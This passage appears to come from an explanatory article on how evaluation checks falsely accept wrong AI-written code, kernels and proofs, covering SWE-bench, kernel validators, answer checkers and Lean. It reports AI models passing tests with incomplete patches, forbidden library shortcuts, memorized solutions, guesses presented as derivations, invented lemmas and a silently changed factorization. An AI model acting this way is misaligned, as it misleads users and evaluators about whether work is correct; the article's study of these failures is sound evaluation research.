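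One problem was to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution converted its list to a set before returning it, and Python sets do not keep their items in order. The code passed the original tests but failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

Scores fell for almost all of the 26 models. Where a model gave one solution per problem, the published percentages convert into counts:

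| Model | Original score | Score with added tests | Passes that were wrong | Wrong solutions that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 of 145 (14%) | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 of 120 (13%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 15 of 85 (18%) | 15 of 94 (16%) |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% | 8 of 56 (14%) | 8 of 116 (7%) |
| Vicuna 7B | 11.6% | 11.0% | 1 of 19 (5%) | 1 of 146 (1%) |

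These counts treat a solution as wrong only if it fails the larger set of tests, which may still miss errors.

The last column is *q* in the earlier score formula. Weak tests raised GPT-4's HumanEval score by 12 points and Vicuna's by less than one, because *q* rose with accuracy. If *q* were constant, the least accurate models would have gained the most. The rise is probably because a strong model's wrong code fails only on rare cases, while a weak model's wrong code fails on the first test.

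The added tests also changed rankings. Two open models based on Code Llama had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests, and both overtook it on the new ones.

Liu and colleagues found errors in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, 11% of the total. One was supposed to check whether a date was valid. A missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st of every month, and none of the original tests included such a date.

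### Accepted patches on SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from changes to real software. Each task starts from an issue, a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood at the time, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests from the project, including those that the developers submitted with their own fix, which the model has not seen. In 2024, OpenAI selected a subset of 500 tasks, called SWE-bench Verified, with the help of software engineers.

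Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three coding tools had written and SWE-bench had accepted. The benchmark had run only the test files that the human fix changed. When Wang and colleagues ran the rest of each project's tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests on which a patch and the human fix would give different results. It succeeded for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. A difference is not always an error, since an issue may leave some behavior unspecified. In a sample of 77 of these patches, they judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. They estimated that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, which had raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points. The true share would be higher if many of the undecided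 patches were also wrong.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics package. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy failed to create a point with ordinary coordinates and gave an error that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The human fix repaired the faulty check for imaginary numbers. The tool's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let SymPy accept imaginary coordinates.

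*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a higher share. It used stronger tests to recheck 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 systems ranked highest at the end of 2025, and these tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% (394 tasks) to 62.2% (311 tasks), which put it in fifth place. The original tests had passed its patches for 83, or 44%, of the 189 tasks it failed under the stronger tests.

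In one task, Django, a package for building websites, had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a password that was already text. Twenty-five patches did not convert the password to text and would fail if someone had set a number as the password.

Yu and colleagues also read 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others. These look like partial solutions, although the type of error cannot show whether a model knew its fix was incomplete.

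The 19.8% depends on the new tests, which GPT-5 wrote with access to the human fix. Manual inspection found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict because they required details specific to that fix. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to 15%. If the inspection missed other overly strict tests, even 15% would be too high.

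### Tests that reject correct code

The original SWE-bench tests have the same fault. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

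In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced one way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a task in Pylint, a program that looks for mistakes in Python code, loaded a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentioned that name, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description did not specify. One SymPy task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

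A correct solution to the stated problem can also fail such tests. The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so 59.4% is not a rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the 500. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best reported score had already reached 80.9%.

A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the human solution. OpenAI found that every model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning attributed it to a later version of Django. Passing such a problem is weak evidence of a model's ability to repair unfamiliar software.

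OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark on which it had found less memorization, but the benchmark's tests also accept wrong patches. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than the 14.6-point drop on SWE-bench Verified.

### Numerical programs for graphics chips

Some correct programs do not give exactly the same output. A computer that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gets 0.6000000000000001, but if it adds the last two first, it gets 0.6. This matters for GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models on graphics chips, because a fast kernel often adds numbers in a different order from the reference program. Benchmarks for such kernels therefore accept an output *x* if it is close enough to the reference output *y*:

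|*x* − *y*| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |*y*|

KernelBench, a common benchmark, applies this test to five random inputs of a single size. For ordinary 32-bit numbers, both tolerances are 0.0001.

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested this kind of check on 24 kernels, 15 of them correct and 9 with planted bugs typical of language models. A check with one fixed input size accepted all nine faulty kernels. Sarkar's stronger check ran each kernel on 30 inputs of varying size in each of two number formats and compared the results with a reference calculated at higher precision. It rejected all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. After Sarkar added one more faulty kernel and one more correct one, the stronger check rejected all 10 faulty kernels and accepted all 16 correct ones on each of five types of graphics chip.

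Whether a test catches a bug can depend on the input size, as it did with one faulty softmax kernel. Softmax turns a row of numbers into shares that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each number and dividing by the total. The chip processes numbers in blocks, so a row of three may occupy a block of four with one spare place. The kernel must treat the spare place as minus infinity, which adds nothing to the total. The faulty kernel put a 0 there, which adds *e*⁰, or 1. For the row (0, 0, 0), it would return three shares of 1/4 instead of 1/3. A row of 256 numbers leaves no spare places, so the kernel returns the right answer. It passed all ten tests with regular sizes and failed six of ten with sizes chosen to leave spare places.

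Random values can hide a bug too. RMSNorm, another common operation, divides each number in a row by the square root of the row's mean square. One of Sarkar's faulty kernels omitted the square root. Test inputs are often drawn from the standard normal distribution, which makes the mean square and its square root both close to 1. In a single row of 16,384 such numbers, the mistake typically changes the output by about 0.6%, which is within a 1% tolerance. If every input were twice as large, the output would be about half the correct value.

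Some of the nine bugs are easier to catch. One kernel omitted a factor of 1/2, so its results were twice as large as they should be. Sarkar attributes its acceptance to a loose tolerance, but at KernelBench's tolerance of 0.0001, the kernel would pass only if every correct output were below about 0.0001 in size. The bugs that depend on the input size are better evidence about real benchmarks. Because Sarkar planted all the bugs, the results can't be used to estimate how often models introduce them.

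Li, Song and colleagues (2026) provide such an estimate in *KernelAudit*. They checked the verdicts of six existing validators, the programs that accept or reject kernels, against an audit of 716 kernels. In the two main collections of generated kernels, the audit found evidence of wrong output in between 4.0% and 10.1% of the kernels that a validator had accepted, excluding those on which the audit reached no verdict. One kernel in the audit produced correct output on its first run and wrong output on the next two. The validators also rejected between 5% and 12% of the kernels that passed the audit.

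Far more of the accepted kernels, between 52% and 68%, called a ready-made library where Li and colleagues required the model to write the code itself. These kernels' outputs could be correct, so comparing outputs cannot detect the shortcut at any tolerance. The figure depends on that requirement, because the original prompts did not ban all library calls. Human reviewers using a rubric that allowed declared library use found fault with an estimated 44% to 52% of the accepted kernels, compared with 56% to 71% in the audit.

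*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) measured the same shortcut by timing. Models had to write kernels in FlyDSL, a specialized language. Kimi K2.6 got 23 operations right, but FlyDSL code accounted for more than half of the running time in only 10. The figures for Qwen3.7-Max were 23 and 11. Claude Opus 4.7 relied less on the shortcut, with 24 correct operations and 26 that ran mainly on FlyDSL code.

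### Generated inputs and general properties

Testing more inputs catches more errors, but how many more depends on the bug. If half of the generated lists have an even length and their numbers rarely repeat, 20 random lists miss the error in the median function about once in a million attempts. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, 1,000 random inputs all miss it 37% of the time. If it fails on only one of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit numbers, 1,000 random inputs will almost certainly miss it. This is why Sarkar and EvalPlus use inputs chosen to be awkward. When Sarkar removed sizes at block edges, the check no longer caught any of the size-dependent bugs.

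Generated inputs also need correct outputs to compare with. EvalPlus took these outputs from reference solutions, so an error in a reference solution could make EvalPlus reject correct code. Some inputs have no correct output, such as an empty list when the task is to find the median. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote explicit conditions on valid inputs for 83 of the 164 problems.

Property-based testing does not need stored outputs. The programmer states a property that every correct program must have, and a tool generates inputs to look for a violation. For example, changing the sign of every number in a list must change the sign of its median. The faulty function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and −2 for [−1, −2, −3, −4], so it violates the property, and the tester does not need to know that the right answer is 2.5. Similarly, doubling every input should leave the output of RMSNorm practically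 unchanged, and testing this property exposes the missing square root.

Such properties are necessary conditions, and a wrong program can satisfy several at once. A program meant to return the median might instead return the average of the smallest and largest numbers. That average changes sign when every number in the list does, does not depend on the order of the list and always lies within its range. For [1, 2, 9] it is 5, while the median is 2.

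For a few tasks, a set of properties is together enough to show that an output is correct. A sorted list, for example, must be in order and contain exactly the items of the original. An empty list meets the first condition and a copy of the input meets the second, but only the correct answer meets both. Checking both conditions fully verifies each output the tester examines, but it doesn't show what the program does with untested inputs.

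### Planting bugs to measure the tests

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. If a mutant behaves differently from the original and still passes, the tests have a gap.

A correct median function averages the two middle values of an even-length list. Suppose a mutant returns the higher one instead. It passes the first three tests because none uses an even-length list. Measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, would reveal this gap too, since the averaging line never runs. But coverage can mislead, since a test on the list [5, 5] would run that line and the mutant would still pass. The average and the higher value are both 5.

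Liu and colleagues compared these approaches by choosing small subsets of their tests for each HumanEval problem:

| Tests used | Average tests per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Chosen to preserve coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Chosen to catch mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Chosen to catch other models' wrong solutions | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Full set | 764.1 | 76.2% |

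The mutants led to better tests than coverage did, but other models' real mistakes led to the best tests. A mutant differs from the correct program by one small change, while a model's wrong solution may come from misunderstanding the problem.

Yu and colleagues tried to make mutants more like those mistakes. They had a language model write plausible patches that passed the existing tests but contained a subtle fault, then write new tests to reject them. Tests based on coverage had exposed wrong patches in 198 of the 500 tasks, and adding these mutants raised that to 251. *Probe to Generate* (2026) used variants of a patch in a similar way on a Django task. The developers' tests checked a function that makes text safe to display on a web page, but not a second function that processes web addresses and depends on the first. A variant that left the second function unrepaired passed all of the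 developers' tests.

Some mutants behave exactly like the human fix, so a test that rejected one would be rejecting correct code. Yu and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each mutant was equivalent to the fix. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs.

### Proving that two programs agree

Where equivalence checking works, it proves that two programs give the same output for every input, including those the tests miss. If there are few possible inputs, a computer can try them all. A function of two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, but a function of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. For larger problems, a checker must reason about the code itself. Liu and colleagues describe equivalence checking as the ideal, but consider it difficult even in specialized areas and out of reach as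 a general method for benchmarks.

The tests that Wang and colleagues generated can prove that two patches behave differently, but not that they are equivalent, because the search for such tests may miss a difference.

Exact equivalence is also the wrong standard for many tasks. It would reject a correct kernel that adds numbers in a different order, and a correct patch that behaves differently in cases the issue doesn't specify. An equivalence check also accepts programs that reproduce errors in the reference. A program proved equivalent to HumanEval's faulty date checker would still reject every date that falls on the 31st. A formal proof that a program meets a written specification doesn't need a reference program, but the specification can also contain mistakes.

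### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

In software projects, maintainers, the people responsible for a project, review changes before merging them into the code. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the decision whether to merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. It cites experiments by METR in which models with high scores on earlier benchmarks often produced patches that maintainers would not accept.

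More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each. They divided the grading criteria into those that would block a merge and those that affect only quality. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and the others receive a weighted score. The criteria combine several kinds of check:

- Ordinary tests check the behavior of the patch. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the patch, so that a different function name does not cause a rejection.
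- The benchmark runs the model's own tests on the original, unrepaired code, where they must fail. This catches tests that pass whatever the code does, but a test that always fails would meet the condition as well.
- Limits on which files and how many lines may change catch unnecessary edits.
- A language model judges qualities such as readability against instructions from the maintainer.

The task authors checked their grading for false acceptances by trying to pass it with deliberately wrong or incomplete solutions, and for false rejections by writing valid solutions that differed from the reference. Lu and colleagues report a false acceptance rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. The company made this comparison itself, and outsiders cannot easily repeat it because the company keeps the tasks private to prevent memorization.

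Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blocking criteria and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the model has to find and fix both. This requirement targets the incomplete fixes that made up about a third of the errors Yu and colleagues classified. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Stricter grading explains only part of these drops, because the tasks also became larger.

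These scores measure more than correctness. In one task from the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all warnings through a new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The program's output was exactly as required, but the patch failed a blocking criterion because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer would agree with that rejection, although a user who wants working code today might call it false.

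Maintainers also merge code with mistakes in it. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and Cognition often found unhandled cases when it reviewed the original changes. During one audit, an AI agent found a security hole in code that a project had merged, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

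## Mathematical solutions with a right answer or a plausible proof

A correct solution must have a correct final answer, but a lucky guess or a calculation with two errors that cancel can produce the same answer. Comparing the final answer with a reference answer therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning holds.

Inequality problems often reward one particular guess. Suppose a problem asks for the largest constant *C* such that, for all positive *a*, *b* and *c*,

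*a*/(*b* + *c*) + *b*/(*c* + *a*) + *c*/(*a* + *b*) ≥ *C*

In one problem, *C* is the largest constant for which *a*/(*b* + *c*) + *b*/(*c* + *a*) + *c*/(*a* + *b*) ≥ *C* for all positive *a*, *b* and *c*. With *a* = *b* = *c* = 1, the sum is 3/2. A model that answers 3/2 for that reason alone is right, but this case proves only that *C* cannot be larger than 3/2. The solution must also show that the sum never falls below 3/2. Adding 1 to each fraction turns the sum into (*a* + *b* + *c*) × [1/(*b* + *c*) + 1/(*c* + *a*) + 1/(*a* + *b*)]. For any positive *x*, *y* and *z*, (*x* + *y* + *z*)(1/*x* + 1/*y* + 1/*z*) is at least 9. The three denominators add up to 2(*a* + *b* + *c*), so the product is at least 9/2, and subtracting the three 1s leaves at least 3/2.

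The same guess fails if the denominators change slightly:

*a*/(*a* + *b*) + *b*/(*b* + *c*) + *c*/(*c* + *a*) ≥ *C*

The symmetric case again gives 3/2, but the values 1, 10 and 100 give about 1.17. The largest possible *C* is 1. Replacing every denominator with *a* + *b* + *c* makes each fraction smaller, and the new fractions add to 1, so the original sum is always above 1. With the values 1, *t* and *t*², the sum approaches 1 as *t* grows. A checker that compares only final answers would accept the guess for the first problem and reject it for the second, although the reasoning was equally poor in both.

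### Grading the steps as well as the answer

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, measured how often right answers come with sound reasoning. They collected solutions by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 204 competition problems, of which 146 asked for an answer and 58 for a proof. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning in three rounds of review. The results for the 146 answer problems were:

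| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training collection | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 (80.1%) | 58 (39.7%) |

When used to judge whole solutions, the answer check accepted 59 of 88 unsound solutions, a false acceptance rate of 67%. On the hardest problems, every solution it accepted was unsound.

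Guo and colleagues classified 34.1% of the flawed solutions as guesses, a category that includes generalizing from examples or a pattern. A guess written up as a derivation is close to a confabulation, even when the answer is right. Another 59.8% contained logical fallacies, which can be ordinary mistakes rather than confabulations.

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reported a wider gap. Its test set, IneqMath, has 200 new olympiad-level problems. In 96 of them the model must find the best constant, as in the examples above, and in 104 it must choose the correct relation between two expressions from six options. One language-model judge compared the final answer with the reference answer. Four others each checked for one kind of fault: generalizing from a few numerical examples, skipping steps, treating approximations as exact, and miscalculating.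 To count as correct, a solution had to satisfy all five judges.

| Model | Right answer | Passed all five judges | Share of right answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 8% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

Grok 3 mini gave more right answers than any other model tested, and o3 had the most solutions that passed. The default limit of 10,000 tokens per response may partly explain o3's low answer score, because its overall score rose to about 31% with a higher limit. Raising the limit did not change o1's score, which stayed at 8.0%.

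On average, 85.0% of solutions skipped a necessary step and 59.7% generalized from examples. Some of these verdicts are probably wrong, because a single false alarm was enough to fail a solution, and the step judges' verdicts matched the human grades 71% to 96% of the time on solutions that people had also graded. The arithmetic judge was the least reliable, but it failed only 6.8% of solutions, so it cannot explain much of the gap.

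How much it matters that the model guessed depends on what the user wants. An engineer who needs the value of *C* and can test it on many inputs loses little from a guess. A user who asks for a proof needs the reasoning itself. A student who copies a guessed solution may learn to try only the case *a* = *b* = *c*.

Training that rewards every right answer also rewards successful guesses. Guo and colleagues blame this kind of training for the flaws they found, but they couldn't test that explanation because both of their models had been trained this way. They also write that 57.7% of the solutions they sampled from OpenMathReasoning were flawed, but their table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers with sound reasoning, which would make the flawed share about 42%.

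### Research problems without a final answer to compare

When a problem asks for a proof, even a weak check of the final answer is often impossible. To test models on such problems, a group of mathematicians published *First Proof* in February 2026, with ten questions from their own research. They encrypted their unpublished solutions so that no model could have seen the answers. Anyone could take part, and the organizers did not grade the attempts. For some problems in OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, people selected the best of a few attempts, so the successes do not measure what the model could do alone.

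A taxonomy from June 2026 sorts the failures of public models on these questions into four types:

- The proof cites a source or result that does not exist.
- It presents an unproved claim as a standard result, and the argument depends on that claim.
- It answers a different question without saying so.
- Its parts work separately but do not fit together into a proof of the whole.

A citation check can miss the second type. An audit of eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively small model, did not confirm any invented citations but found at least one such unproved claim in every proof. Eight proofs across three questions are too few to estimate a general rate.

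The second round had controlled testing and formal grades. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems, with 24 hours for each system and no human help. The systems produced 39 solutions, and at least two specialists refereed each one without knowing which system had written it. Seven problems received at least one passing solution. A solution could pass with errors if the referee was confident that another specialist could fix them without further review.

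Referees repeatedly found that solutions treated routine steps in great detail and rushed the hardest ones. One example is a probability problem in which some objects have weights that add up to 1, and each object is kept independently with probability *p*. The task is to find every *p* for which the chance of keeping a total weight of at least *p* is at least *p*, whatever the weights.

One example is enough to rule out a value of *p*. With three weights of 1/3 and *p* = 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two objects remain, which has a probability of 0.352, so *p* = 0.4 fails. Proving that the inequality holds for every set of weights is much harder, and the human solution did so only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, apart from some special values.

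The system from the University of California, Los Angeles ruled out the values it should have, which was the easy half of the proof. For the hard half, it relied on two lemmas that it attributed to published papers. The referees said that neither lemma seemed to appear in those papers, and they showed with a counterexample that one was false. The correct easy half and the citations made the proof look better than it was. The referees' reports don't show whether the model invented the lemmas or misremembered real ones.

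Results improved in October, when First Proof (2026) tested five systems on another ten problems. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind them, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of correct solutions:

| System | Main model | Submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 10 | 9 |
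| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more than in June, when both relied on GPT-5.5 Pro. Ten problems per round are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and the organizers also changed the problems and the scoring between rounds.

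Under the new scoring, solutions scored between −1 and 1 and declining a problem scored 0, so a bad solution could lose points. Such a rule discourages confabulation. If every wrong solution scored −1 and every right one 1, submitting would raise a system's score on average only when its solution was more likely right than wrong. Siege declined five problems.

Weak citations persisted. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

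### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, a week before First Proof published these results, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, far more than 30 referees could read in two days. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), an internal model wrote the manuscripts, which reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, which can invalidate a theorem even when every other line looks like competent mathematics.

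The three withdrawals out of 722 papers include only errors that someone found within a day, so they don't establish an error rate of 0.4%. The error rate also depends on the number of failed attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If, for illustration, we assume that OpenAI's selection let through 1% of the failed attempts, about 37 of the 372 published results, or 10%, would be wrong.

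*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes about half of the manuscripts as unverified at release, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's selection for those.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check. It treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A small program called the kernel uses a fixed set of logical rules to check whether the object has that type.

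Lean defines "4 is even" to mean that some number *r* satisfies 4 = *r* + *r*. A proof consists of the number 2 and evidence that 4 = 2 + 2, which Lean's kernel confirms by doing the addition. If someone supplies 3 instead, the kernel rejects the proof.

A proof about all numbers is a function. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even takes any *m* = *r* + *r* and *n* = *s* + *s*, and returns *r* + *s* with evidence that *m* + *n* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*). The kernel checks this function once, and the result covers every pair of even numbers, whereas tests of a program cover only the inputs tried.

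A Lean proof is thus a certificate. The kernel checks it the same way whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it, and an invented step fails like any other wrong step. A checker also has to reject proofs that use the keyword `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a statement without a proof, or that add an assumption as a new axiom. If a proof does neither, and the kernel has no bug, the check is complete for the formal statement.

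Independently written checkers protect against a bug in any one kernel. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, relied on this safeguard in November 2026, when he released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines long, that he had found with Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that within a day dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines and several separate checkers had accepted it. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library then certified both the proof and the statement. The statement needed separate attention because no proof checker can verify that it is actually the Riemann hypothesis.

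Lean also rejects correct arguments that leave out steps, so a failed attempt does not prove that the idea is wrong. But sometimes the missing step is a real gap. The same work describes a paper submitted to a number theory journal, where a reviewer suggested formalizing the argument in Lean. Doing so exposed a gap in the proof.

### A formal statement with the wrong meaning

A small mistake in translation can turn a false claim into a provable one. Take the claim "Some prime number greater than 2 is even." It is false, because every even number greater than 2 is divisible by 2. The following Lean code appears to prove it:

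```
theorem even_prime :
    ∃ n : ℕ, (n.Prime ∧ n > 2) → Even n :=
  ⟨4, fun _ => ⟨2, rfl⟩⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The formal statement therefore says that there is a number *n* such that, if *n* is a prime greater than 2, then *n* is even. The number 4 satisfies this because it is even, and nothing requires it to be prime. The correct translation has "and" in place of the arrow:

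```
∃ n : ℕ, n.Prime ∧ n > 2 ∧ Even n
```

This statement has no proof. The kernel made no error in accepting the first version, since that version is true.

Lean's conventions can cause similar surprises. Lean defines 1/0 as 0 so that division always gives a result, which makes the statement "some real number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0" true. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, so that anything follows from them.

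Other translations are true and meaningful but too weak. For the second inequality above, someone might prove in Lean that the sum is always at least 1/2. That is correct, but the problem is to find the largest constant, which is 1. A faithful translation must include both the claim that the sum is always at least 1 and the claim that no larger constant works.

Models do make such mistakes, but it is harder to establish how often. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give individual cases but do not estimate a rate. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result rules out a program that translates every possible text faithfully, but it gives little indication of how often translations of ordinary theorems go wrong.

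### A written proof that differs from the formal one

Lean checks only the formal proof, so even if the formal statement is right, the accompanying paper may contain a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean.

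The wrong factorization has the right degree and the right roots, 1 and −1, but it repeats −1 instead of 1. The false eigenvalue list {4, 4, 1} similarly contains only true eigenvalues, but with the wrong multiplicities. Substituting *x* = 0 shows that the factorization is wrong, because it gives −1 and the polynomial gives 1. GPT-6 Astra used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the original proof would have falsely accepted it, although the theorem was true and Lean had worked as intended.

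Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI had released a paper with about 230,000 lines of Lean. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it proves less than the paper states. A second bound differs between the paper and the Lean code in both its formula and its method of proof.

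*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* mentions a dispute over whether the formal theorem captures the informal one. These two mismatches, however, concern intermediate results, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. They argue that the paper's own argument needs the same review as any other written proof, but don't claim that it is wrong. That review matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with *m* + 4.

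### Auditing the formal statement

The most direct audit is for an expert to read the formal statement, a need SiliconANGLE (2026) notes in its report on ten results from OpenAI's Astra. This is far less work than reading the proof, because the proof's length doesn't matter. But the expert has to follow every definition in the statement, since a wrong definition of "prime" would be as harmful as a wrong arrow.

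Language models can help with the comparison. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* asks a model whether the theorem a proof establishes matches the original problem. It gives the model a restated theorem instead of the entire proof, so there is less text to compare. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes lemma, and it identified the extra derivative in under four minutes. They then compared the paper with the code by hand.

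Another option is to translate the Lean statement back into English and compare it with the original. This requires a second faithful translation, an objection Bastounis and colleagues raise about whole proofs. If the model translated the Lean statement's "if … then" as "and", the English would match the original claim and hide the error.

An auditor can also use Lean to test a statement by altering it, much as mutation testing alters programs. One test replaces the conclusion with something that is always false. In the faulty example, this gives "there is a number *n* such that, if *n* is a prime greater than 2, then a falsehood holds". Lean still accepts a proof with *n* = 4, because 4 is not prime, so the statement can be proved whatever its conclusion. The same test exposes contradictory assumptions. It does not expose the weak inequality with the constant 1/2, because assuming that *a*,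 *b* and *c* are positive does not allow anyone to prove a falsehood. To catch that mistake, the auditor has to notice that the task was to find the largest constant.

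## Automatic answer checkers and what they reward

Most mathematics benchmarks require a short final answer rather than a program or a formal proof, and an automatic checker compares that answer with a reference answer. The measurements so far suggest that these checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. If they often accepted wrong ones, confabulations would regularly raise benchmark scores.

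### From a written response to a verdict

Suppose the reference answer is 0.5 and a model's response ends with "the probability is 3/6." A rule-based checker reaches its verdict in three steps:

1. It extracts the final answer, "3/6.", usually by looking for a box or phrase that the instructions told the model to use.
2. It normalizes the text by removing details that don't affect the meaning, such as spaces and the final period.
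3. It compares the result with the reference. The texts "3/6" and "0.5" differ, so it converts both to numbers and accepts the answer if they agree within a tolerance.

Checkers need more than a numerical comparison when the answer is a formula. To compare (*x* + 1)² with *x*² + 2*x* + 1, some checkers subtract one from the other and use algebra software to test whether the difference is zero.

A correct answer can fail at any of these steps. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and ran four checkers on the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were meant to handle. In one configuration of a widely used library, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. Models don't produce such rewrites in the same proportions, so these figures are not error rates for any benchmark.

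### Precision and recall

Two measures describe a checker's mistakes. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both for three rule-based checkers on responses from an open reasoning model. GPT-4o supplied the correct verdicts, and it agreed closely with two human graders on a sample of 1,000 responses. Precision was at least 0.98 everywhere, but recall varied:

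| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
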